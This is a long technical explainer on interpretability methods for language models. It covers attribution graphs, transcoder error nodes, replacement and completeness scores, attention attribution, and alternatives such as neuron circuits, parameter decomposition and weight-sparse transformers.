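The graph still shows which error nodes fed the refusal features and how strongly. A researcher could use this to choose words to investigate, correct their spelling one at a time, and see when readable features replace the errors. But the model might refuse the corrected request for a different reason. For example, it could refuse a clearly written request for malware because of its subject, and the garbled one because of its odd spelling.

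### What the error nodes might be doing

Researchers can try to infer what an error node does from its connections and from the effects of removing it. The AI Safety Camp team began with a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. At the last word before the verb, error nodes in successive layers were strongly connected to one another, but not to the features in the same layers.

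The team's preferred explanation for this was that the model may have been building features gradually. Anthropic calls this idea cross-layer superposition. A network may have more layers than a computation needs, so it can spread a single step over several of them. For example, a feature for plural subjects might need a strength of 6, with layers 16, 17 and 18 each adding 2. An SAE trained on layer 16 would then find only a weak version of the feature.

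The team tested this hypothesis by restoring 25 features in layers 18 and 19, which recovered most of the lost performance. If restoring those features had changed nothing, the errors would have had to influence the verb by another route, and the team would have rejected the hypothesis in its original form. But the recovery doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the error nodes might contain ordinary missing features that help to activate the same 25.

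The team also removed error nodes from a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the early layers this made little difference. Removing them from all of layers 11 to 18 cut the model's score to about 0.3, where 1 is normal performance. One would expect this pattern if the work were spread over many layers, but also from self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a small loss but not for a large one.

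An error node at layer 24 was the only one in the circuit with a negative effect on the correct verb, even though two of the circuit's strongest arrows led into it. The team suspected that error nodes in the last layers had a different function from the others, so a single explanation may not cover them all.

The team tried to test the idea more directly with crosscoders, but the crosscoders were unsuccessful. A crosscoder calculates one shared set of feature strengths from several layers and uses it to reconstruct the activation at each layer. If a feature is clear at layer 18 and faint at layer 16, training favors learning its direction at both layers. The team had planned to describe each layer with these directions and check whether the circuit then relied less on error nodes.

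A commenter on the team's report raised the more mundane possibility that the error nodes only keep activations within their normal range. This would be likely if only the nonlinear error described by Engels and colleagues mattered for the verb. If the linear error mattered, the partly formed features might be weak and occupy several dimensions. An SAE would then have to use several features to represent them, for a small gain in accuracy.

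One of the researchers replied that swapping error nodes between prompts pushes the model towards the other form of the verb. Errors that only kept activations in a normal range would not be expected to do this. The commenter agreed that this made the normal-range explanation much weaker, but thought both effects might be present. The swap is good evidence that error nodes contain information about the particular sentence, but it can't show whether that information consists of half-built features or complete ones that the SAEs failed to learn.

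## Scoring how much of a graph is explained

Swapping error nodes between prompts shows that they contain information about a sentence, but not how much of an answer depends on them. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node in an attribution graph influences the output, and what share of that influence starts at error nodes. They use two scores. The replacement score is based on whole paths from the prompt to the output, while the graph completeness score is based on the inputs to each node.

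### Influence along every path

Both scores start from the weights on the graph's arrows, which can be positive or negative. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value, so that −3 becomes 3.
2. Divide the weights arriving at each node by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Put these shares in a matrix *A*, where the entry in row *v* and column *u* is the share of node *v*'s input that comes from node *u*.
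4. Multiply the shares along each path through the graph, and add up the results for all paths between the same two nodes.

Matrix algebra does the last step for every pair of nodes at once:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *A* covers paths of one arrow, *A*² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. Arrows only run forward through the model, so no path can loop and the sum ends at the longest path. The expression on the right follows from the matrix version of the rule that 1 + *x* + *x*² + … equals 1/(1 − *x*).

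The entries of *B* can be understood as probabilities in a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk follows one incoming arrow, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share. The entry of *B* for the output and an earlier node is the chance that the walk passes through that node. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, because only those nodes have no incoming arrows.

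The replacement score is the chance that the walk ends at a token. No arrows lead into error nodes, so a path that starts at a token can't pass through one. The score is therefore also the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone.

For the completeness score, let *f*(*v*) be the share of node *v*'s input that comes from tokens and features. The score is the average of *f*(*v*) over all nodes that receive input, weighted by their influence on the output *t*:

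completeness = Σ *B*(*t*,*v*) *f*(*v*) / Σ *B*(*t*,*v*)

The output itself counts with a weight of 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out both definitions in this form.

### A small graph

Suppose a feature gets 0.7 of its input from a token and 0.3 from an error node. The output gets 0.8 of its input from that feature and 0.2 from a second error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.56. The first error node has an influence of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on the output, and the second has an influence of 0.2. The replacement score and the two error influences add up to 1.

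For completeness, the feature has *f* = 0.7 and a weight of 0.8, and the output has *f* = 0.8 and a weight of 1:

(0.8 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 1) = 1.36/1.8 ≈ 0.76

The backward walk explains why this is higher than 0.56. Replacement is the share of *walks* that never reach an error node, while completeness is the share of *steps* that don't lead to one. A walk can reach an error node only on its last step, so if an average walk has *n* steps, the definitions imply that

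completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement)/*n*

In the small graph, every walk takes one step and 80 percent take a second, so *n* is 1.8, and 1 − 0.44/1.8 again gives 0.76. Longer paths make the two scores diverge. In the earlier example of seven steps that each lose a tenth to errors, replacement is 0.48 but completeness is 0.90.

Both scores count a feature as explained whether or not anyone knows what it means. If nobody could interpret the feature in the small graph, the graph's replacement score would still be 0.56.

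### When contributions cancel

Taking absolute values can make an important error node look negligible. Suppose an output receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The total is 2, and the error supplies half of it. But the absolute values add up to 20, so the error's share is only 5 percent.

Errors can also have a large share but no net effect. If a feature contributes +2 and two error nodes contribute +5 and −5, the errors cancel on this prompt, but their share is 10/12, or 83 percent.

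Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero. The error's share is then 1/11 in the first case and 5/7 in the second, so this doesn't recover the net effect either. If the signs were kept, the shares in the first case would be 500, −450 and 50 percent, and it's hard to say what a path strength of −450 percent means.

The choice of output also matters. Ameisen and colleagues combine several likely next tokens, weighted by probability, while Zhuo and colleagues trace only the most likely one. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free software library, by default traces the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95 percent of the probability. Users can also trace the difference between two logits. This better explains why a model preferred one token, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out before the absolute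 values are taken. The Steerling example, where a small remainder decided the choice, is one such case of preference.

### Why cross-layer graphs score higher

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with graphs from their 18-layer research model for a sentence that ends in "telephone". They built one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and one with a separate transcoder for each layer, using 10 million features in both cases:

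| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one example, not averages over the 260 evaluation prompts, but the paper reports that switching to cross-layer transcoders was also the biggest improvement overall.

The completeness scores are almost the same, so an average step is about as likely to reach an error node in either graph. The formula above gives about 1.95 steps per walk for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer one. If the per-layer graph had the same completeness but only 1.95 steps, its replacement score would be about 0.57. Most of the gap in replacement scores therefore comes from path length. Ameisen and colleagues separately measured path lengths of 2.3 for cross-layer and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, which fits this explanation.

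The higher score isn't necessarily an improvement, because the shorter path may be less accurate, as in the Copenhagen example.

### What pruning does to the scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80 percent of the total. They then score each remaining arrow by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence, and keep the top arrows until these account for 98 percent of the total score. This typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 arrows.

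When they score a pruned graph, they count whatever they removed as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the result depends heavily on the node threshold:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph with 236 nodes falls 0.13 short of full completeness, and the default graph falls 0.30 short. Pruning the default graph to keep it readable therefore probably accounts for more than half of its gap, by removing features that somebody could have inspected. The score alone doesn't separate these features from the transcoder's errors, so a pruned graph's score is most useful next to the unpruned graph's score.

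Pruning a graph can even raise its score, although the graph then shows less. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025), a joint project of several AI labs and research groups, describes adding each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values, so opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a node receives +6 from one feature, +1.5 from another and −2 from an error node. The error's share is 2/9.5, or 21 percent. If pruning removes the feature that supplies +1.5, the error becomes −0.5 and its share falls to 0.5/6.5, or 8 percent.

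Lindsey and colleagues also compared pruning with training a sparser transcoder. For a graph of a given size, they got the best replacement scores by combining the two. They recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

The diagrams in research papers are usually much smaller than pruned graphs, because researchers group similar features and show only the interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem". Others score them using different definitions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and counts only the grouped ones as explained. A forum summary of the project, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports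 an average replacement score of 0.53 and completeness of 0.83 for two circuits about capital cities. These scores can't be compared with scores for whole graphs, which count every feature as explained.

### Scores that answer different questions

Anthropic's research on attribution graphs produced four kinds of figure that people could easily take for the same thing:

| Measure | Result | What it answers |
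|---|---:|---|
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | How much of the MLP outputs does the transcoder miss when it reads the original model's activations? |
| Next-token match | 50% | How often does a copy without error correction choose the same token as the original? |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | In a corrected copy, how much influence reaches the output through features alone? |
| Satisfying insight | about a quarter of prompts | How often do researchers feel that they learned something from the graph? |

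The first three results are for the 18-layer model, and the replacement score is for the "telephone" example. The estimate of satisfying insight comes from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Haiku's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, nearly twice that of the smaller model, even though its transcoder had three times as many features.

An error of 11.5 percent is compatible with a 50 percent match because errors compound in an uncorrected copy. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, since the test left out the model's most confident predictions. The replacement score doesn't measure matching, because a corrected copy always matches. A graph with a high score can still be unhelpful if its features are hard to interpret or if the interesting step happened in the frozen attention patterns.

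The name "replacement score" can be confusing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the score with measures of reconstruction, and uses "replacement" for how well the whole substitute model matches the original's predictions. The paper prefers measures of replacement, on the grounds that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour by itself.

An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows that one kind of measure can improve while the other gets worse. They trained GPT-2 transcoders further so that a copy of the model without error nodes would predict the same tokens as the original. The KL divergence between the two improved clearly, falling from 0.33 to 0.20, and the unexplained variance hardly changed. But the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They had hoped the extra training would make error nodes less important, and they dropped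 the idea, though they suspect a different balance in the training loss might have worked.

They found another mismatch with skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from the MLP's input to its predicted output. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active features, but mostly had lower replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the linear connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. The replacement score counts only the part of a prediction that started in features or tokens, while reconstruction error is the same wherever a correct prediction came from.

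Within one design, better reconstruction usually goes with a higher replacement score, so researchers train transcoders on reconstruction and hope the replacement score rises too. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a transcoder works the same way as the original. For example, the earlier transcoder that computed 3*x* in place of *x*² would get 1.0 on both scores at *x* = 3.

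### Recent comparisons

The most careful recent comparison is by Zhuo and colleagues, who published it in November 2026. They trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. All four had 32,768 features per layer but chose which ones to activate in different ways:

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
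|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JumpReLU: a threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK: the top 10 in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK: one budget for a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK: the top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK, the paper's own method, had the best scores. Compared with choosing ten features in every layer, it reduced unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point but raised the replacement score by 0.04. The location of the improvement may matter more than its size. With ten features per layer, unexplained variance was over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 and under 4 percent in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK shifted features towards the middle layers, which improved 27 layers and made the last nine worse.

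JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. Taking absolute values might add to this effect, because extra features that largely cancel each other still reduce the error's share of the total. A small advantage in replacement score therefore means little if the graph has many more features to interpret. Zhuo and colleagues give only averages, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of prompts contributes to the smaller differences between methods.

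They kept a prompt only if the model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82 percent, and if that token was rare and hadn't already appeared in the text. This excludes trivial predictions and simple copying, but also every case where the model is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation.

The Qwen graphs and Anthropic's example have nearly equal replacement scores, at 0.617 and 0.61, but completeness is 0.90 for Qwen and 0.80 for Anthropic's model. Applying the formula to Qwen's averages gives roughly four steps per walk, about twice as many as in the "telephone" graph. So the Qwen graphs lose less to errors at each step, but their walks have more steps. The completeness scores alone would suggest that Qwen's graphs are much better explained, while the replacement scores alone would suggest no difference.

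Draye and colleagues report higher scores on smaller models, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Better reconstruction doesn't obviously account for the difference, since their transcoders explained 70 to 80 percent of the variance and Zhuo and colleagues' best one explained 73 percent. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, compared with Qwen's 36, and the prompts also differed. For example, Draye and colleagues' sample graph, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is for a prompt asking GPT-2 for the opposite of "large".

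Scores also vary with the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scored graphs built from SAE features for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Some of the features describe a whole turn instead of one token. Both scores rose as conversations got longer, whichever SAE the graphs used. Graphs that used the SAE with both kinds of feature scored highest at every length, although its reconstruction error was slightly larger than that of an SAE with only token-level features (0.167 compared with 0.162).

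## Unexplained computation that carries no error mark

Replacement and completeness scores count influence as unexplained only if it starts at an error node. A graph can therefore get a perfect score and still leave out the step a reader most wants explained. Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways this happened in their own graphs. The most damaging was their treatment of attention, which made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

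### Frozen attention

An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head moves information between columns in its own way. A head computes two vectors for every token, a query and a key. How much a token's column takes from an earlier token's column depends on a score, which is the later token's query multiplied by the earlier token's key:

score = *q*·*k*

A function called softmax then turns the scores for all the available tokens into shares that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern. The local replacement model treats the pattern recorded on one prompt as a constant, so its graphs show what information the heads moved but not why they moved it.

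In one of their examples, a short text recalls visiting Aunt Sally and then stops at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, arrows run directly from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the logit. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not why it chose that word over other earlier words, such as "visiting" and "sad". "Sally" differs from those words because it came straight after "Aunt", which is also the latest word in the text. Attention heads called induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and older methods had already explained them in two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a kind of step backward. Yet its replacement score would be 1.0 if all the influence on the output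 came through the "Sally" features.

The second example is a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers 1776 as A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku answers B, and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". A model that picked B at random could produce much the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these mattered, but they could only guess how the features led the model to B.

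Freezing attention can also make an important word appear to have little effect. When Haiku completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns, an effect the graph omits.

### Breaking a score into pairs of features

A score is a product, so researchers can expand it in the same way as (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*). Each column is a sum of features, a constant and an error term. Let the *a*s be the parts of the later token's column and the *b*s the parts of the earlier token's column. If *W* combines the matrices that produce queries and keys, then

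score = sum of *a*ᵢ·*W*·*b*ⱼ over every pair of parts

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "expects a name" with "is a name". This is called query-key (QK) attribution. Its drawback is the number of pairs. If a hundred features are active on each token, one head has 10,000 pairs of features for every pair of tokens. A prompt of 200 tokens has about 20,000 pairs of tokens, which makes 200 million terms for that head. Doubling the number of active features per token would quadruple the total.

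Error terms also account for a larger share of a product than of a sum. Suppose a query and a key each equal 10, with 8 from features and 2 from an error term. The score is 100, but only 8 × 8 = 64 of it comes from features alone. The other 36 percent involves at least one error term, although error makes up only 20 percent of the query and of the key.

The first substantial results came from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They handled the number of pairs by listing the largest terms first. They also had to identify which heads were responsible for each arrow in a graph. Information can travel between distant layers through any chain of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. So they trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers, where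 they could work out each head's contribution separately. This made arrows through an MLP inexact, because SAE features don't replace the MLP's computation as transcoder features do.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. "Sally" had a feature for being an aunt's name because other heads had already copied information to it from "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to suppress it in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many, so later heads had probably been compensating for the change.

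In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads gave high scores to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a choice between options. Experiments that moved these features to the wrong options supported this explanation. But when the researchers asked how the model recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from the question. Their method explained the choice of letter but exposed a gap earlier in the computation, which the error nodes at least marked.

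Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism they had not expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly generic noun features on the word "banana", which did not clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference came from two sets of attention heads. One set, which they call concordance heads, gave high scores when the colour matched the fruit, and the other gave high scores when the colour did not match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question.

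A large QK attribution doesn't explain why a token received attention, because softmax makes tokens compete. If one token scores 5 and its only rival scores 1, the first gets 98 percent of the attention. If the rival scores 8, the first gets 5 percent. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the rivals, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also name each head for what it does on a particular prompt, and expect it to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic tool that lets researchers examine a head's behaviour over a wide range of text.

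### Replacing attention layers or making them sparser

Researchers have also tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report training a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate one of a model's attention layers. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and training was difficult to improve.

Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multi-token transcoders, whose features each move information using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature was restricted to one head, about two to four times as many features had to be active for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread single attention tasks over several heads, so a graph that assigns each head a single task could be misleading. However, multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention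 patterns, so they can't explain them. The team was therefore also working on a method that pairs each query feature with only one key feature, so that the number of pairs would grow linearly with the number of features instead of quadratically.

Full replacement has worked on a small scale. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer model with sparse parts and recovered an induction circuit. The model was too limited to show much else, and the paper leaves larger models to future work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few directions in which queries and keys align, such as directions for categories of words. It says the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

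The alternative is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives every attention head a gate for each pair of tokens. Further training penalizes open gates, and the penalty weakens automatically whenever the model's predictions get too much worse. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 percent. Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

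Draye and colleagues then built attribution graphs for the ordinary and the sparse GPT-2. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of the attribution behind an average arrow. Computing the attributions took minutes per graph instead of hours. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 percent of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The researchers could then see that the keys in those five heads came mainly from features for "opposite" and "large".

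Draye and colleagues did not make such graphs for OLMo-7B, because training the transcoders would have required too many resources. More importantly, the simple graph explains the sparse model, not the original GPT-2. Further training may have replaced a diffuse method in the original with a neater one that predicts text almost equally well, just as Clock and Pizza both add correctly. This doesn't matter to a developer who uses the sparse model, but it does matter to someone studying the original, and the sparse model's graph would not show whether the method had changed. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

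### Features that stay inactive

A graph of active features also has no nodes for inactive ones, so a reader can't see what suppressed them. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are suppressed when the model recognises a name or a question. They are active for the invented name "Michael Batkin" but not for "Michael Jordan". If Haiku makes up a fact about someone, it may be because these features were off when they should have been on.

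Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 5 from the wording of a question and −8 from features for a familiar name. The total is −3, so the feature's activation is zero. Zero may be the correct value, in which case there is no reconstruction error and therefore no error node. The reader sees a path from the name to the invented fact, but can't see that the name also suppressed the "can't answer" feature, which allowed the model to answer.

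Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. They can't add all of them, because nearly all of a transcoder's millions of features are inactive on any one token. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in a pair. This method works when researchers can think of the right comparison.

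They suggest a more automatic search that ablates active features one at a time and records which inactive ones switch on. This would find the feature in the example, because removing the −8 raises its total to 5. But if two features each supplied −8, removing either one would leave the total at −3, and the search would miss it.

The transcoder's fixed weights, which don't depend on a prompt, are also hard to study because many of them connect unrelated features. A natural filter would keep only the connections between features that are often active together. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it, so the filter would discard the connections that explain the suppression.

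### Labels that are too coarse

Even when the right features are active and have nodes, their labels can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it stood for a particular kind of context. A researcher who saw one of these features in a single graph could easily label it "say 'during'" and never notice that the model used a different feature on another prompt.

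The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have a more general "during" feature but would capture less of the model's computation. Using a smaller transcoder can thus reduce one kind of unexplained computation while increasing another, and only the second kind shows up in the error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues make their graphs readable by grouping features with similar meanings by hand into "supernodes". A diagram might show a single box labeled "say 'during'", for example. The grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since boxes with the same name can contain different features. The researchers typically tested their explanations by changing a whole group at once, which can confirm that the group has the expected effect but not that every feature in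 it fits the label.

They could check labels exactly in arithmetic, because they could run the model on every sum in a range. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, based on the text in which it was active. It actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, which is only two of the ten ordered pairs of final digits that give a sum ending in 5. The label was correct for every sum on which the feature was active, so active examples alone could not have exposed the mistake. Finding it required checking sums such as 7 + 8, where the feature should have been active according to the label but was not.

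No such complete check exists for most concepts. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the problem must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features". They count the gap between what people think a feature means and what it represents as another major source of error. This gap doesn't appear in any error node, because the feature's contribution to the graph is exact whatever people call it.

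### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers want to do without learned features. An MLP computes a list of numbers, its neurons, and then multiplies each by a fixed vector and adds up the results:

MLP output = *n*₁*w*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*w*ₘ

Neuron activations are part of the model's own calculation, so a graph made of neurons has no reconstruction error. The usual objections are that neurons are hard to interpret and that too many contribute to any behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the second objection, arguing that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when built from neurons instead of these coordinates. With a better attribution method, roughly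 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same performance.

This removes the error term, but some of the computation may remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues also asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The diagram leaves out the other 234. They had excluded another 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

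The labels of some chosen neurons fitted only loosely. The automatic description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top prediction in the expected way, but changing the "state" group didn't alter it. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

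Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since developed an automated system to describe them. Their attribution method also freezes attention patterns, so a neuron graph of "Aunt Sally" would have the same gap as the original graph.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests neurons more strictly by keeping only the few dozen most active neurons in a layer for each token. This makes the comparison with sparse features fairer but reintroduces reconstruction error. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than a constant average would. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the output, a model built from pruned neurons matched the original's predictions more closely than one built from transcoders, although its reconstruction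 error remained much higher. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

The paper also casts doubt on many transcoder features. In the later layers of the models it studied, over half of all feature activity typically came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The other features often failed to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 also appeared in a second run, while the layer had 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A graph could have few error nodes and still consist largely of features that another training run would not produce.

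However, neurons' weaker activations mixed several meanings, although their strongest were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Gemma represented the Russian word for "red" with three neurons that each had several meanings, while a transcoder had features specifically for red. Transcoders were also far better at representing particular two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the intended phrase in about 76 percent of cases, while the best-matching neuron was most active on it in almost none.

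Graphs of pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from one widely used family of transcoders, but not lower than graphs from some simpler transcoders. Keeping all the neurons would give a perfect score of 1.0, but it would only reproduce the MLP without explaining it. The absence of an error term is therefore little evidence by itself that a graph explains the MLP. The graph should be judged by how many of its units somebody can describe accurately.

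### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks up the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ + Δ

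Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction *v* from the activation and writes one direction *u*. Training aims for a decomposition in which only a few subcomponents are necessary for any token and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This is stricter than requiring only that the rest can be removed all at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so the method should count both as necessary.

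The decomposition covers attention as well as MLPs, and its subcomponents can span several heads. One attention layer used only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which gives 720 possible pairs. These pairs belong to the model's weights, so researchers don't have to find them again for each prompt. In one pair, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" interacts with a key subcomponent for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is".

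The remainder Δ is a marked gap, much like an error term. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss without it, then with fewer subcomponents too:

| What the model keeps | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those marked as necessary | 2.94 | 12% |

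The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well. Removing the marked remainder raises the loss by 0.01. Removing the subcomponents that the method treats as unnecessary on each token raises it by another 0.22. An explanation of a single prompt would therefore mostly miss computation in subcomponents that the decomposition found but left out for that prompt. Δ does not measure this omission, so it can be small even when the explanation misses much more.

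Adversarial tests confirm that discarded subcomponents can matter. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They would like a more robust decomposition, but don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many parts of a network that hardly matter in normal use, and a short explanation has to leave something out. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

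They also say that their graphs show which subcomponents influence which, but not what happens when several interact at a non-linear step. The subcomponents themselves are comparatively easy to interpret and score about as well as transcoder features on an automated test of coherence, so the unexplained part is largely how they combine.

### Networks with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a different kind of unit can reduce the unexplained part. The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

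One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
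3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it selects the matching mark.

This explains why the head attends where it does, which the "Aunt Sally" graph could not. The diagram has no error node and omits no nodes for readability. But the explanation covers only this task, which uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

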